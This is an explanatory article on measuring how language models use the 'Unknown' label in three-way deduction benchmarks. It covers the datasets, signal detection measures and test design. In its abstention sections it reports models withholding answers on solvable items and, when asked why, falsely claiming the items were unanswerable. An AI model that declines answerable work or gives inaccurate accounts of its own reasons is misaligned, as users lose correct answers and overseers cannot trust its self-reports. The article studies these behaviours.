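# Prompting language models to answer "Unknown" correctly in three-way deduction tasks

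## The task: True, False and Unknown

In a three-way deduction task, a language model receives a set of premises and a conclusion and must choose one of three labels. True means the premises prove the conclusion, False means they prove its negation, and Unknown means they prove neither. Researchers use these tasks to test whether a model can work out what follows from a text and recognise when the text leaves a question open. A model that reads a contract or a list of eligibility rules needs both abilities, because many of the questions people have about such documents can't be answered from the text.

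Models often get the Unknown label wrong, and how often depends partly on the prompt. A prompt can mention or omit the label, define it, give examples of it, or ask for reasoning before the answer. Each of these choices can make a model answer Unknown more or less often, and whether that is an improvement depends on which items it affects.

### Entailment and the three labels

Premises S entail a conclusion H, written S ⊨ H, when H is true in every possible situation in which all the premises are true. The premises need not actually be true. *Learning Deductive Reasoning from Synthetic Corpus based on Formal Logic* (Morishita, Morio and colleagues, 2023) gives an example with two premises, that the Earth revolves around the sun and that, if it does, it has no seasons. Together they entail that the Earth has no seasons. The second premise and the conclusion are false, but the inference is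 valid, so a model that answered False because the real Earth has seasons would be wrong.

With ¬H for the negation of H, the three labels are:

- True: S ⊨ H
- False: S ⊨ ¬H
- Unknown: S ⊭ H and S ⊭ ¬H

A determinate item has the correct label True or False, and an Unknown item has the correct label Unknown. Negating an item's conclusion swaps True and False but leaves Unknown unchanged.

*Compositional Consistency-Guided Decoding for Three-Way Logical Question Answering* (Huang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) defines the labels this way and assumes that S is consistent, meaning that all the premises can be true together. The definitions need this assumption because contradictory premises entail every statement, including both H and ¬H. Such contradictions arose in *Prove What You Can* (2026), which describes a system that translates English premises into formulas and then looks for proofs. A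 repair step changed 378 of the system's labels, 52 of them wrongly, and in 41 of those 52 cases the formulas contradicted one another. The program tried to prove the conclusion before its negation, so in all 41 cases it found a trivial proof and answered True.

### A worked example

Take three premises:

- Every nurse in the clinic is vaccinated.
- Ana is a nurse.
- Ben is not a nurse.

"Nurse" means a nurse in the clinic throughout, because otherwise Ana might work somewhere else and nothing about her vaccination would follow. "Ana is vaccinated" is True, since the rule about nurses applies to her. "Ana is not vaccinated" is False, since the premises entail its negation.

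"Ben is vaccinated" is Unknown. Showing this requires two situations that fit every premise, one in which the conclusion is true and one in which it is false. All three premises hold if Ben is a doctor who has had the vaccine, and they also hold if he is a doctor who has not, so they do not determine whether the conclusion is true.

The premises support neither True nor False. A reader can easily choose False by mistake, reasoning that nurses are vaccinated and Ben is not a nurse, so Ben is not vaccinated. This error, called denying the antecedent, treats "every nurse is vaccinated" as if it meant "only nurses are vaccinated". A reader who relies on background knowledge may instead choose True, because clinics tend to vaccinate all their staff and Ben is therefore probably vaccinated.

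Further premises could resolve the Unknown about Ben. Adding "Only nurses are vaccinated" makes the answer False, while adding "Every doctor in the clinic is vaccinated" and "Ben is a doctor in the clinic" makes it True. The answers about Ana do not change in either case, because in ordinary deduction a new premise can resolve an Unknown but cannot change a True or a False, as long as the premises remain consistent.

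### Open and closed worlds

The answer about Ben is Unknown only under the open-world assumption, which treats a statement as unknown if the premises neither prove nor refute it. Under the closed-world assumption, a statement that the premises do not prove is false. The closed-world assumption suits a train timetable, because a timetable lists every train and a traveller who finds none at 3 a.m. can conclude that none runs. A witness statement calls for the open-world assumption, since there may have been a red car that the witness did not mention.

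Applied to the clinic, the two rules agree about Ana and disagree about Ben:

| Conclusion | Open world | Closed world |
|---|---|---|
| Ana is vaccinated | True | True |
| Ana is not vaccinated | False | False |
| Ben is vaccinated | Unknown | False |
| Ben is not vaccinated | Unknown | True |

So someone who answers False on Ben may have made a logical error or may have correctly applied the closed-world rule to a task that does not use it, and we cannot tell which from the answer alone.

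Tafjord, Dalvi Mishra and Clark (2020), in *ProofWriter*, built test questions under both the closed-world and open-world assumptions. Their answering procedure is the same for both until the last step. It derives everything that follows from the facts and rules, then searches the results for the statement, and then for its negation. If it finds neither, the closed-world version answers False to a positive statement and True to a negated one, while the open-world version answers Unknown to either.

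The closed-world rule can also contradict the premises. From the single premise "Ana or Ben is on call", one can derive neither that Ana is on call nor that Ben is. The rule therefore makes both statements false, but the premise requires at least one to be true. One remedy is the local closed-world assumption, which applies the rule only to predicates that someone has declared complete.

### Where the test items come from

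Four kinds of test material recur in research on the task, and each has its own way of producing Unknown items.

ProofWriter, a dataset from Tafjord and colleagues, consists of short theories that a program generated from English templates, with facts such as "Charlie is blue" and rules such as "If someone is blue then they are kind". The hardest questions used in most studies need five steps of inference. For the open-world version, the team recomputed every answer under the open-world assumption and balanced the questions across the three labels. A statement is Unknown if applying the rules until nothing new appears produces neither the statement nor its negation.

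Repeatedly applying rules to known facts is called forward chaining, and it is slightly weaker than full logic. *TANSAR* (2026), a paper on knowledge editing, reports that forward chaining reproduces the official label on all 600 questions in a selection used by several studies. But Raza and Milic-Frayling (2025), in *Instantiation-based Formalization of Logical Reasoning Tasks using Language Models and Logical Solvers*, found six ProofWriter items labelled Unknown whose premises settle the conclusion through a contradiction.

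Both findings can be true because forward chaining uses each rule in one direction only. Suppose that the clinic premises include "Cara is not vaccinated" and that the conclusion is "Cara is a nurse". If Cara were a nurse, she would be vaccinated, so the right label is False. Forward chaining gives Unknown instead, because no fact establishes that Cara is a nurse and the rule about nurses therefore never applies to her. A model that reasons perfectly is marked wrong on such an item, though six items in 600 would change its score by only one percentage point.

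For *FOLIO*, Schoelkopf, Zhao and colleagues (2022) had students and researchers trained in logic write 487 sets of premises and about 1,430 conclusions, and translate every sentence into first-order logic, the standard formal language for statements about "all" and "some". An inference engine then checked the labels against the formulas. In one story, the premises list six types of wild turkey and state that Tom is a wild turkey but is not one of the first five types. "Tom is an Ocellated wild turkey", the sixth type, is True; "Tom is an Eastern wild turkey" is False; and "Joey is a wild turkey" is Unknown, since no premise mentions Joey. The writers created the Unknown items by choosing conclusions that the premises neither prove nor disprove. The test set has 87 True, 78 False and 61 Unknown items.

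People leave out common-sense premises when they write, so the FOLIO team had to add those that a proof required, for example that if place A is inside place B and B is inside place C, then A is inside C. Without such additions, a conclusion that looks obvious would strictly be Unknown. The items are hard for people too. Annotators who knew first-order logic labelled 95.98% of the test set correctly, while students without that background labelled 61.82% correctly.

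Some of FOLIO's labels are also wrong. *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS* (2026) corrects 17 validation labels (about 8.4% of the set) that conflicted with the dataset's own formulas. A flawless reasoner would have scored roughly 92% on the original labels. *TANSAR* also suggests that some labels are wrong, since a logic solver agreed with the label on only 187 of the 199 validation items whose premises it could parse.

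Formal Logic Deduction (FLD) is a dataset by Morishita and colleagues. A program generates a random proof tree, in which the starting facts are the leaves and the statement they prove is the root. It then gives each formula a random English wording and mixes in irrelevant facts that resemble the relevant ones. The conclusion is the root for a True item and the negation of the root for a False item. For an Unknown item, the program deletes some of the leaves, so that the remaining facts neither prove nor disprove the conclusion. Because the wording is random (one component might be "the hamburger", another "answer"), knowledge of the world doesn't help.

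An FLD item of this sort can look very much like a provable one, with only one link of the proof missing. In the FOLIO example, by contrast, a reader can see without any reasoning that Joey is absent from the turkey story. Success on the easier FOLIO cases may therefore not carry over to FLD, even though both datasets use the same label.

Syllogisms, which are much older, have two premises that relate three terms using "all", "some", "no" or "some are not". The premises "Some nurses are runners" and "Some runners are singers" imply nothing about nurses and singers, since the runners who sing may not be the runners who are nurses. There are 64 possible pairs of premises. *A Systematic Analysis of Large Language Models as Soft Reasoners* (2024) reports that 27 of them have at least one valid conclusion and 37 have none, so enumerating the pairs yields the "nothing follows" items.

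The count assumes that every term applies to at least one thing and that the conclusion may relate the outer terms in either order. *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (2025) also adopts both conventions. Without the first, "All bakers are singers" and "All bakers are runners" would not yield "Some singers are runners", because there might be no bakers. "Nothing follows" is a stronger claim than Unknown in the other datasets, because it covers every conclusion of the permitted forms, while Unknown in FOLIO covers only the one stated conclusion.

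### Logical Unknown and a model's own doubt

In all four datasets, Unknown is correct when the premises don't determine whether the statement is true or false, regardless of who reads them or how well. A model may also answer Unknown for other reasons, such as failing to find a proof that exists. Huang and colleagues call the logical case genuine underspecification, and use "epistemic Unknown" for a model that answers Unknown even though the premises determine the answer.

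A model may answer Unknown because it has shown that no proof exists, or because it stopped searching too early. When the correct answer is Unknown, both get full marks. The two cases are hard to tell apart even during the reasoning. One proof is enough to justify True, but Unknown requires that there be no proof in either direction, and a search that stopped too early ends without a proof, just like a search that could never have found one.

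Ling, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*, gave three commercial models determinate items from FLD and FOLIO and varied the name of the third option beside True and False. "Indeterminate", "I don't know" and the random words "Triangular" and "Cerulean" all attracted about as many answers as "Unknown". The random words shifted the rate by at most 6.2 percentage points. One model wrote that it would use "Cerulean" as "a placeholder for uncertainty". The models evidently used the third option for undecided cases, whatever its label.

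The team then asked the models to explain their Unknown answers by choosing between two options: the model could not solve the item, or the item was objectively unanswerable. Between 94.6% and 100% of the replies selected the second option. All of these items had a determinate answer, so a model's explanation does not show whether it failed to solve an item or the item was unanswerable. The Unknown answers were still not arbitrary, since the same models gave them far more often on true Unknown items than on determinate ones.

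Ling and colleagues trace part of the confusion to instruction tuning, which teaches a pretrained model to follow instructions and answer in the expected form. Training examples in which the model abstains because a question has no answer look the same as those in which it abstains because the question is hard, and both receive the same reward. This is a plausible interpretation of how models behave before and after tuning, but the team did not examine the training examples.

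Both training and the prompt affect when a model writes Unknown. A few-shot prompt shows the model several solved examples before the test item. Chain of thought is reasoning the model writes before its final answer, often because the prompt asks it to think step by step.

### Two opposite errors

A model invents a verdict when it answers True or False on an Unknown item, as in the claim that Ben is not vaccinated. It withholds a verdict when it answers Unknown on a determinate item, for instance because it fails to apply the rule about nurses to Ana. (It can also confuse True with False, but Unknown plays no part in that mistake.)

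Models differ in which of these errors they make. The PaLM 2 models in *A Systematic Comparison of Syllogistic Reasoning in Humans and Language Models* (2023) rarely answered "nothing follows". Claude Sonnet 4.5, however, withheld a verdict on 72.6% of determinate FOLIO items when Huang and colleagues gave it the formulas and allowed no written reasoning. A prompt that encourages Unknown can therefore help one model and harm another.

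## How to tell better judgement from a mere shift toward Unknown

A model that answers Unknown to every item has an Unknown recall of 100%, because recall counts only the Unknown items. *Instruction Boundary* (Ling, Tang and colleagues, 2025) reports this behaviour on a set of FLD and FOLIO items, half of them Unknown. When the prompt suggested an answer in advance, GPT-3.5-turbo and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct got every Unknown item right and every determinate item wrong, for an overall accuracy of 50%. GPT-3.5-turbo had scored 48.75% under the ordinary prompt, so its accuracy rose slightly even though it no longer distinguished the two kinds of item.

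A prompt can raise Unknown recall either by helping the model recognise which conclusions the premises leave open or by making it more likely to answer Unknown to any item. The second also raises the false-Unknown rate, so researchers need results on both the items the premises settle and the items they leave open to tell which happened.

### Counting the answers

A confusion matrix has a row for each correct label and a column for each answer. Suppose a test has 100 items per label, and when a model answers True or False to an item whose correct label is True or False, it is right 90% of the time. Under prompt A, the model answers Unknown to 40% of the Unknown items (its Unknown recall) and to 10% of the True and False items (its false-Unknown rate). Under prompt B, these rates are 80% and 40%.

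| Correct label | A: True | A: False | A: Unknown | B: True | B: False | B: Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | 81 | 9 | 10 | 54 | 6 | 40 |
| False | 9 | 81 | 10 | 6 | 54 | 40 |
| Unknown | 30 | 30 | 40 | 10 | 10 | 80 |

The usual measures all come from these counts:

| Measure | Definition | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown recall | Correct Unknowns ÷ Unknown items | 40% | 80% |
| False-Unknown rate | Wrong Unknowns ÷ determinate items | 10% | 40% |
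| Unknown precision | Correct Unknowns ÷ all Unknown answers | 66.7% | 50% |
| Coverage | True and False answers ÷ all items | 80% | 46.7% |
| Accuracy on answered items | Correct True and False answers ÷ all True and False answers | 67.5% | 77.1% |
| Overall accuracy | Correct answers ÷ all items | 67.3% | 62.7% |

With Prompt B, Unknown recall doubles and accuracy on answered items rises by almost ten points, but overall accuracy falls because the prompt gains 40 correct Unknowns and loses 54 correct verdicts.

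Accuracy on answered items is misleading here because the two prompts have different coverage. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares a model that answers 5% of questions with 99% accuracy to one that answers 80% with 90% accuracy. The second model might also reach 99% if it answered only the 5% it was most confident about, so the paper compares error rates only at equal coverage. All of the paper's questions have answers, but in a three-way task Unknown is sometimes correct, so a perfect model's coverage would equal the share of determinate items, which is 66.7% in the example.

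Unknown precision depends heavily on the test set. *AbstentionBench* (2025), a collection of datasets with unanswerable questions, reports precision close to 1 for most models on most of its datasets and concludes that models rarely abstain too much. But Ling and colleagues, in their study of the added Unknown option, found a false-Unknown rate of 34.5% on determinate items from FLD and FOLIO. Their main test contained no items whose correct answer was Unknown, so precision there was zero no matter how rarely a model answered Unknown.

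"Recall" has more than one definition. *Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2024), a survey of abstention, defines abstention recall with a denominator that also includes wrong answers to answerable questions. By that formula, prompt A scores 33.9% and prompt B 71.4%. *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026) uses a similar definition and warns that it differs from recall on the unanswerable questions alone.

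Zhang and colleagues also note that a model can make fewer false claims by withholding answers at random. Replacing a random third of prompt A's verdicts with Unknown would raise recall to about 60% and the false-Unknown rate to 40%. Prompt B does better than this, reaching 80% recall at the same false-Unknown rate, but the model may still judge no better with prompt B than with prompt A.

### Sensitivity and criterion

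Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study perception and memory, separates how well an observer distinguishes two kinds of case from how readily the observer reports one of them. Under this theory, each item gives the model some amount of evidence that the premises leave the conclusion open, and the model answers Unknown when that evidence exceeds a threshold. Unknown items give more evidence on average than other items, but the distributions overlap, so lowering the threshold raises both Unknown recall and the false-Unknown rate.

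With R for Unknown recall and F for the false-Unknown rate, the theory yields two numbers:

- Sensitivity: d′ = z(R) − z(F)
- Criterion: c = −[z(R) + z(F)] / 2

The function z turns a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve, so z(0.5) = 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. Sensitivity is the distance between the two distributions in standard deviations, and is zero if the model cannot tell the items apart. The criterion is the threshold's position relative to the midpoint between the distributions. A lower criterion means the model answers Unknown more readily.

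For prompt A, z(0.40) = −0.25 and z(0.10) = −1.28, which gives d′ = 1.03 and c = 0.77. For prompt B, z(0.80) = 0.84 and z(0.40) = −0.25, which gives d′ = 1.09 and c = −0.29. The threshold (c) fell by more than a standard deviation, while sensitivity (d′) hardly changed. If prompt B had only lowered the threshold, recall would have been 78% at a false-Unknown rate of 40%, so the shift accounts for about 38 of the 40 points gained. With only 300 items, the remaining two points could easily be due to chance.

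Subtracting the false-Unknown rate from recall is simpler but misleading here, because it gives 30 points for A and 40 for B, which looks like a real improvement in judgement. Psychologists had the same problem when they studied whether people reason worse about believable conclusions. For about thirty years they compared acceptance rates by subtraction, and most concluded that people distinguish valid from invalid arguments better when the conclusion is unbelievable. *Characterizing belief bias in syllogistic reasoning* (Trippas, Kellen and colleagues, 2018) reanalysed 22 studies with signal detection models and found no such general effect, although the effect of believability seemed to depend on people's reasoning ability.

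Unknown recall and the false-Unknown rate are also useful for comparing models. In the FOLIO test by Huang and colleagues, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had similar Unknown recall, at 88.4% and 81.2%, but GPT-5.2's false-Unknown rate was 41.5%, against Claude's 72.6%. These rates give a d′ of about 1.4 for GPT-5.2 and 0.3 for Claude, so under that prompt Claude could barely distinguish problems whose answer was Unknown from those whose answer was True or False.

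Research on other decisions suggests that changing a prompt mostly moves the decision threshold, or criterion. In *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026) gave 13 models safe and unsafe requests under eight families of system prompt (the instructions that precede a conversation). They counted refusing an unsafe request as a correct detection and refusing a safe one as a false alarm. After allowing for other factors, the prompt family explained 28.6% of the variation in the criterion but only 8.0% of the variation in sensitivity. Clearer instructions made models refuse more but did not reliably help them tell safe requests from unsafe ones.

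*Represented but misread* (2026) reports a similar pattern for models judging whether a text was AI-written. When the prompt gave the share of AI texts as 80% instead of 20%, the criterion shifted toward answering "AI" in 48 of 72 comparisons. Sensitivity changed by 0.14 on average, in no consistent direction. Neither experiment involved deduction, and a prompt that changes how a model searches for a proof might well affect sensitivity more.

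### Where the signal detection model can mislead

The formulas assume that the evidence follows two normal curves of equal width, which may not hold for language models. Cacioli (2026), in *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, measured three models' confidence in their right and wrong answers to factual questions and found unequal widths in all 42 conditions. The narrower curve was 0.52 to 0.84 times as wide as the other.

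A difference in width that large could reverse the conclusion about prompt B. If the curve for determinate items were 0.6 times as wide as the curve for Unknown items, lowering prompt A's threshold until the false-Unknown rate reached 40% would raise recall to only 64%. A recall of 80% at that rate would then be good evidence of better judgement. Researchers can't tell which assumption is right from a single pair of rates per prompt, but they can estimate the widths by collecting confidence ratings, which give several pairs of rates for the same prompt.

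Pooling different kinds of items can also make d′ misleading. Some of FOLIO's Unknown items, for example, are much easier to recognise than FLD's. If a prompt helps only with the easy items, a d′ for the whole set describes neither group accurately. Trippas and colleagues found no systematic difference in width between the distributions in human syllogistic reasoning once they modelled differences between people and between items, so pooling may have produced some of the difference found in earlier analyses.

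Determinate items can also be either True or False, and the overall false-Unknown rate doesn't show how the errors are split between them. A rate of 40% could mean 40% on both kinds, or 10% on True items and 70% on False ones. A prompt that explained negation would help only in the second case. d′ also doesn't measure whether the model confuses True with False.

Rates of 0% and 100% need adjusting because their z values are infinite. A common remedy, the log-linear correction, adds a half to each count and one to each total before computing the rate. The correction can distort d′ when the groups differ in size. A model that answered Unknown to all 300 items in the example would get a d′ of −0.23, although its true sensitivity is zero.

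The criterion can be compared between prompts on the same items, but less well between datasets. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, a study of when models choose to act, that a criterion estimated from two-way labels depends on each test's mix of examples.

### When more Unknowns pay off

A model that almost never answers Unknown will usually benefit from a lower threshold for that answer, even if its sensitivity stays the same. Whether overall accuracy rises depends on how many Unknown items the test has.

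Let u be the share of Unknown items and a the model's accuracy on the determinate items that it answers. Then:

Overall accuracy = u × R + (1 − u) × (1 − F) × a

Suppose that a new prompt raises recall by ΔR and the false-Unknown rate by ΔF. It gains u × ΔR on the Unknown items. On the determinate items it gives up a share (1 − u) × ΔF of answers, but only those that would have been right cost anything. If a now stands for the accuracy of the answers lost, and the remaining answers do not change, accuracy rises when:

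u × ΔR > (1 − u) × ΔF × a

In the example, the left side is 1/3 × 0.40 = 0.133 and the right side is 2/3 × 0.30 × 0.90 = 0.180. Overall accuracy falls by the difference, 4.7 points.

The result is sensitive to a. The example assumes that the lost answers were as accurate as the rest, but a model may withhold mainly the answers it was likely to get wrong. When Ling and colleagues removed the Unknown option, models correctly answered about 66% of the items they had previously marked Unknown. If a is 0.66, the right side drops to 0.132 and prompt B breaks even.

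The label mix matters just as much. If recall, the false-Unknown rate and the accuracy of 90% all stay fixed, the two prompts score as follows on tests with different shares of Unknown items:

| Test set | Share Unknown | Prompt A | Prompt B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mix of the FOLIO test set | 27.0% | 69.9% | 61.0% |
| Equal numbers of each label | 33.3% | 67.3% | 62.7% |
| Half Unknown | 50.0% | 60.5% | 67.0% |
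| Mix of the 64 syllogistic premise pairs | 57.8% | 57.3% | 69.0% |

The ranking reverses at a share of about 40%. A researcher using FOLIO would reject prompt B, and a researcher using syllogisms would adopt it, even though the model behaves the same way in both cases.

The GPT-3.5-turbo result in *Instruction Boundary* shows the same reversal with real rates. When half the items were Unknown, the prompt that suggested an answer scored 50% and the other prompt scored 48.75%. With equal numbers of each label, they would have scored 33.3% and 39.7%, respectively.

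Overall accuracy also weights all errors equally. Someone checking a contract may prefer prompt B even if it scores lower on a test, because an unsupported "True" or "False" about a clause could do more harm than a mistaken "Unknown".

### Running both prompts on the same items

Items vary in difficulty, so both prompts should face the same ones. McNemar's test, a standard test for paired results of this kind, uses only the items that one prompt gets right and the other gets wrong. Items that both get right or both get wrong favour neither prompt. If n₁ items are right only under A and n₂ are right only under B, the test statistic is:

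(n₁ − n₂)² / (n₁ + n₂)

A value above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level. Suppose prompt B changes the model's answers only by turning verdicts into Unknowns. Then 54 determinate items are right only under A and 40 Unknown items are right only under B. The statistic is 14² / 94 = 2.09, so 300 items are too few to establish that overall accuracy fell. But the same test gives 40 on the Unknown items alone and 54 on the determinate items alone, so both changes are far too large to be chance. Testing only overall accuracy would therefore show no significant difference between two prompts that behave very differently.

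The smallest difference a test can detect depends on how often the prompts disagree. *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026) approximates the smallest difference that McNemar's test has an 80% chance of detecting as 2.802 × √(p/n), where n is the number of items and p is the share on which only one of the two methods is right. In the paper's example, 35 such items out of 200 give a minimum of 8.3 percentage points. The 94 out of 300 here give 9.1 points, and detecting a fall of 4.7 points at the same p would take about 1,130 items.

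The test has several versions. In *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013) recommend the formula above or a variant called mid-p over the "exact conditional" version, which is too cautious. The choice can determine whether a borderline result is significant at the 0.05 level. In one comparison of two models in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026), the formula gave a p-value of 0.049 and the exact version gave 0.054.

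McNemar's test compares accuracy but does not compare d′. To compare d′, researchers can use a paired bootstrap, as Huang and colleagues did for accuracy and the rate of Unknown answers. It draws many random samples of items with replacement, keeps each item's two answers together, and recomputes the difference for each sample. FOLIO has about three conclusions per story, and a model that misreads a story may get several of them wrong, so it would be safer to draw whole stories.

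### Changing one premise so that the label flips

Another design pairs items that have different labels. In the clinic example, replacing "Ana is a nurse" with "Ana is a runner" changes the label of "Ana is vaccinated" from True to Unknown. A model that always answers Unknown, or always answers True, gets only one of the two versions right.

*Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (2020) calls a group of closely related items a contrast set, and counts a model as consistent only if it gets every item in the group right. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to AI agents, using 263 pairs of tasks in which one controlled change determines whether the agent should act or hold back. An agent that always acts or always refuses scores 0% on pairs, and one that acts at random scores at most 25%. The best of 17 models scored 59.5%. On similar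 pairs in a three-way deduction task, random guessing would score at most 12.5%, because the guesser must also choose between True and False.

Variants of a problem can also differ in the rule for reading the premises, as in *ClosureBench* (Belardinelli, Corradini and Leonesi, 2026). There, fixed strategies reach overall accuracies of 70% and 90% but never get every variant right in a set where the correct label changes.

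Paired accuracy still depends on the threshold. If a model's errors on the two versions were independent, it would get 32.4% of pairs right with prompt A and 43.2% with prompt B. Each pair contains one Unknown and one determinate item, so half the items are Unknown, a mix that favours B. Paired scores rule out strategies that ignore the premises, but they do not replace the separate rates.

When editing a problem, replacing a premise is safer than deleting it, because deletion shortens the text and a model could learn to associate short texts with Unknown. The conclusion may still be derivable another way after the edit, so a solver should check the new label. *RobustLR* (2022), which edits the rules of deductive problems, notes that its edits leave the labels unbalanced, and this imbalance brings back the label-mix problem.

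Dong and colleagues use groups of four for tighter control. They ask whether to use a humidifier or a dehumidifier in a room that is either very dry or dangerously wet. Each device is right in one room and wrong in the other, so neither the device nor the room predicts the answer alone. A deduction test could similarly pair each of two facts with each of two rules, so that each fact completes a proof with only one rule.

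### What a study should report

- The full confusion matrix for each prompt, in counts, including replies that contain no label.
- Unknown recall and the false-Unknown rate, with True and False items separate.
- The share of Unknown items in the test, and whether the ranking of the prompts would survive a different share.
- d′ and c with confidence intervals, and any correction for rates of 0% or 100%.
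- The number of items that only one prompt gets right, for Unknown and determinate items separately.
- Results on matched items whose label flips, if the dataset has them.

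## What happens when Unknown is offered as an answer

The smallest change to a prompt is to add Unknown to the list of permitted answers. This can only help on Unknown items, since a model limited to True or False gets all of them wrong. On items whose correct answer is True or False, however, the model can now wrongly answer Unknown. Ling and colleagues measured how often models make this error, and call the resulting excess of Unknown answers "abstention inflation".

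### The cost on items that have an answer

The test used 500 determinate items from FLD and 500 from FOLIO, half True and half False. The FLD proofs were spread evenly from 1 to 20 steps. Three commercial models, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, GPT-5.4-nano and Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, answered every item under two prompts. The first asked whether the hypothesis was true or false and allowed only those two answers. The second asked whether it was true, false or undetermined and also allowed Unknown (on FOLIO, both the question and the option used "uncertain"). Under both, the models wrote out their reasoning before answering.

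| Model and dataset | Accuracy without Unknown | Accuracy with Unknown | False-Unknown rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, FLD | 78.4% | 53.0% | 42.4% |
| GPT-5.4-nano, FLD | 61.9% | 23.2% | 69.4% |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, FLD | 76.5% | 54.1% | 38.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, FOLIO | 87.0% | 75.4% | 19.4% |
| GPT-5.4-nano, FOLIO | 84.2% | 72.0% | 22.2% |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, FOLIO | 88.0% | 79.2% | 15.4% |

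Accuracy fell by 19.8 points on average, and the models labelled 34.5% of the determinate items Unknown. Accuracy fell by less than the false-Unknown rate because some of the withheld answers would have been wrong anyway. In every row, the drop was between 55% and 60% of the false-Unknown rate. If the answers that the models still gave did not change, the models had been right on only about 58% of the items they later labelled Unknown, compared with 50% for a coin toss. They were right on about 91% of the items they continued to answer. So the models mostly withheld answers where they were weakest, and the false-Unknown rate overstates how much usable knowledge was lost.

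Difficulty alone does not explain the pattern, however. Ling and colleagues also added Unknown as a fifth option to four sets of multiple-choice questions, which lowered accuracy by only 1.2 points on average. One set, LogiQA, contains logic questions from Chinese civil-service examinations. GPT-5.4-nano got 50.6% of them right without the extra option, but chose Unknown on only 5.6% when it was offered. On FOLIO, where it had scored 84.2%, it chose Unknown on 22.2% of questions.

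The comparison is imperfect because the two prompts were changed in different ways. The multiple-choice prompt gained only an option, while the deduction prompt also gained the word "undetermined" in its question. The tasks also differ in what a model should expect. One of the four listed answers to an exam question is normally correct, so a model has good reason to pick the best of them, whereas Unknown is a normal answer in a deduction task, with its own truth conditions.

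### The gain on Unknown items

To see whether the models were choosing Unknown indiscriminately, the team gave them 300 Unknown items from each dataset. They labelled 85.1% of these correctly, against the 34.5% of determinate items that they labelled Unknown. The pooled rates give a sensitivity of:

d′ = z(0.851) − z(0.345) = 1.04 + 0.40 = 1.44

The models can therefore tell the two kinds of item apart, but far from perfectly. Under the equal-width signal detection model, a d′ of 1.44 means that a randomly chosen Unknown item looks more open than a randomly chosen determinate item about 85% of the time. The criterion is −0.32, so the models lean towards Unknown. Raising the threshold enough to cut the false-Unknown rate to 10% would also reduce Unknown recall to about 56%. Changing the threshold alone would not give these models both high recall and few false Unknowns.

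These figures pool three models and two datasets whose false-Unknown rates range from 15.4% to 69.4%, so d′ for any one model on one dataset could differ considerably from the pooled value. d′ also can't show whether offering Unknown improved judgement, because it is undefined for prompts that don't allow that answer.

Offering Unknown as an answer could hardly help on determinate items, but on a mixed test it raises overall accuracy once more than about 19% of the items are Unknown. If u is again the share of Unknown items, overall accuracy is (1 − u) × 79.4% without the option and (1 − u) × 59.5% + u × 85.1% with it.

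| Share of Unknown items | Accuracy without the option | Accuracy with the option |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 79.4% | 59.5% |
| 10% | 71.5% | 62.1% |
| 27% (mix of the FOLIO test set) | 58.0% | 66.4% |
| 33.3% (equal numbers of each label) | 52.9% | 68.0% |

Offering Unknown is therefore clearly worth it in a true three-way task, even with models that overuse it. These results are a reason to be careful about adding Unknown as a safeguard to questions that nearly always have an answer.

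### Wording, position and other settings

Ling and colleagues then tested what makes models choose Unknown. Renaming the option, as described earlier, made little difference. They also replaced the three answers with the letters A, B and C, moved Unknown to first or second place in the list, and raised the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its next word.

| Change | Largest effect on the false-Unknown rate, in points |
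|---|---|
| A random word in place of Unknown | 6.2 |
| Letters in place of the answer words | 6.3 |
| Unknown in first, second or third place | 4.1 |
| Temperature 2.0 in place of 0 | 7.4 |

All of these are small compared with the 34.5% of items that received an Unknown answer. Models chose the random word "Cerulean" slightly less often than "Unknown", and the difference was significant in two of six comparisons after correction for the number of tests. Higher temperature slightly raised the rate in the two models whose temperature the team could adjust, so making a model's output more or less random would not remove the problem.

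The team concludes from the random words that an extra option triggers the behaviour, whatever the option means. Their prompts do not quite support this, because the question in the "Cerulean" version still asked whether the hypothesis was "true, false, or undetermined". Since the other two options were "True" and "False", the models may have treated "Cerulean" as meaning "undetermined". A stricter test would offer "Cerulean" below a question that mentioned only true and false.

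The same doubt applies to the team's reply to the objection that better wording could fix the problem. Renaming the option barely changed the rate, which shows that the name is unimportant. But the team did not try a prompt that explained when Unknown is correct, or one that required the model to look for both a proof and a disproof before choosing it.

Proof length had a clearer effect. The models answered Unknown more often on FLD items that needed more steps, with a rank correlation of 0.32 (0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one). But the rate of Unknown answers could exceed 20% even on items that needed only one to three steps.

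The models also gave false Unknowns consistently. When the team repeated the prompt three times on items that had drawn a false Unknown, 66.1% drew it all three times, compared with the 8.2% expected if each answer were an independent draw at the model's average rate. The team infers a stable bias. The result does rule out pure randomness, but items differ in difficulty, and a model that cannot solve a 15-step proof will probably fail on every attempt. The same consistency would therefore appear if the models answered Unknown because they could not solve the items.

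### Whether the models know the answers they withhold

These abstentions can be called an artifact only if the models are able to answer. To test this, Ling and colleagues continued the same conversation after each false Unknown and required the model to answer True or False. About 66% of the new answers were correct. Across the six combinations of model and dataset, accuracy ranged from 52.5% for GPT-5.4-nano on FLD, which is no better than guessing, to 83.4%.

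Some of those correct answers are lucky guesses, and the team corrects for them. Let α be the share of withheld items whose answer the model knows, and suppose that it guesses on the others and is right half the time. The share of correct forced answers P is then:

P = α + (1 − α) × ½, so α = 2P − 1

With P at 66.1%, α is about 32%, and it ranges from 5% to 67% across the six combinations. By this estimate, the model can work out the correct answer in roughly a third of the cases where it wrongly answers "Unknown".

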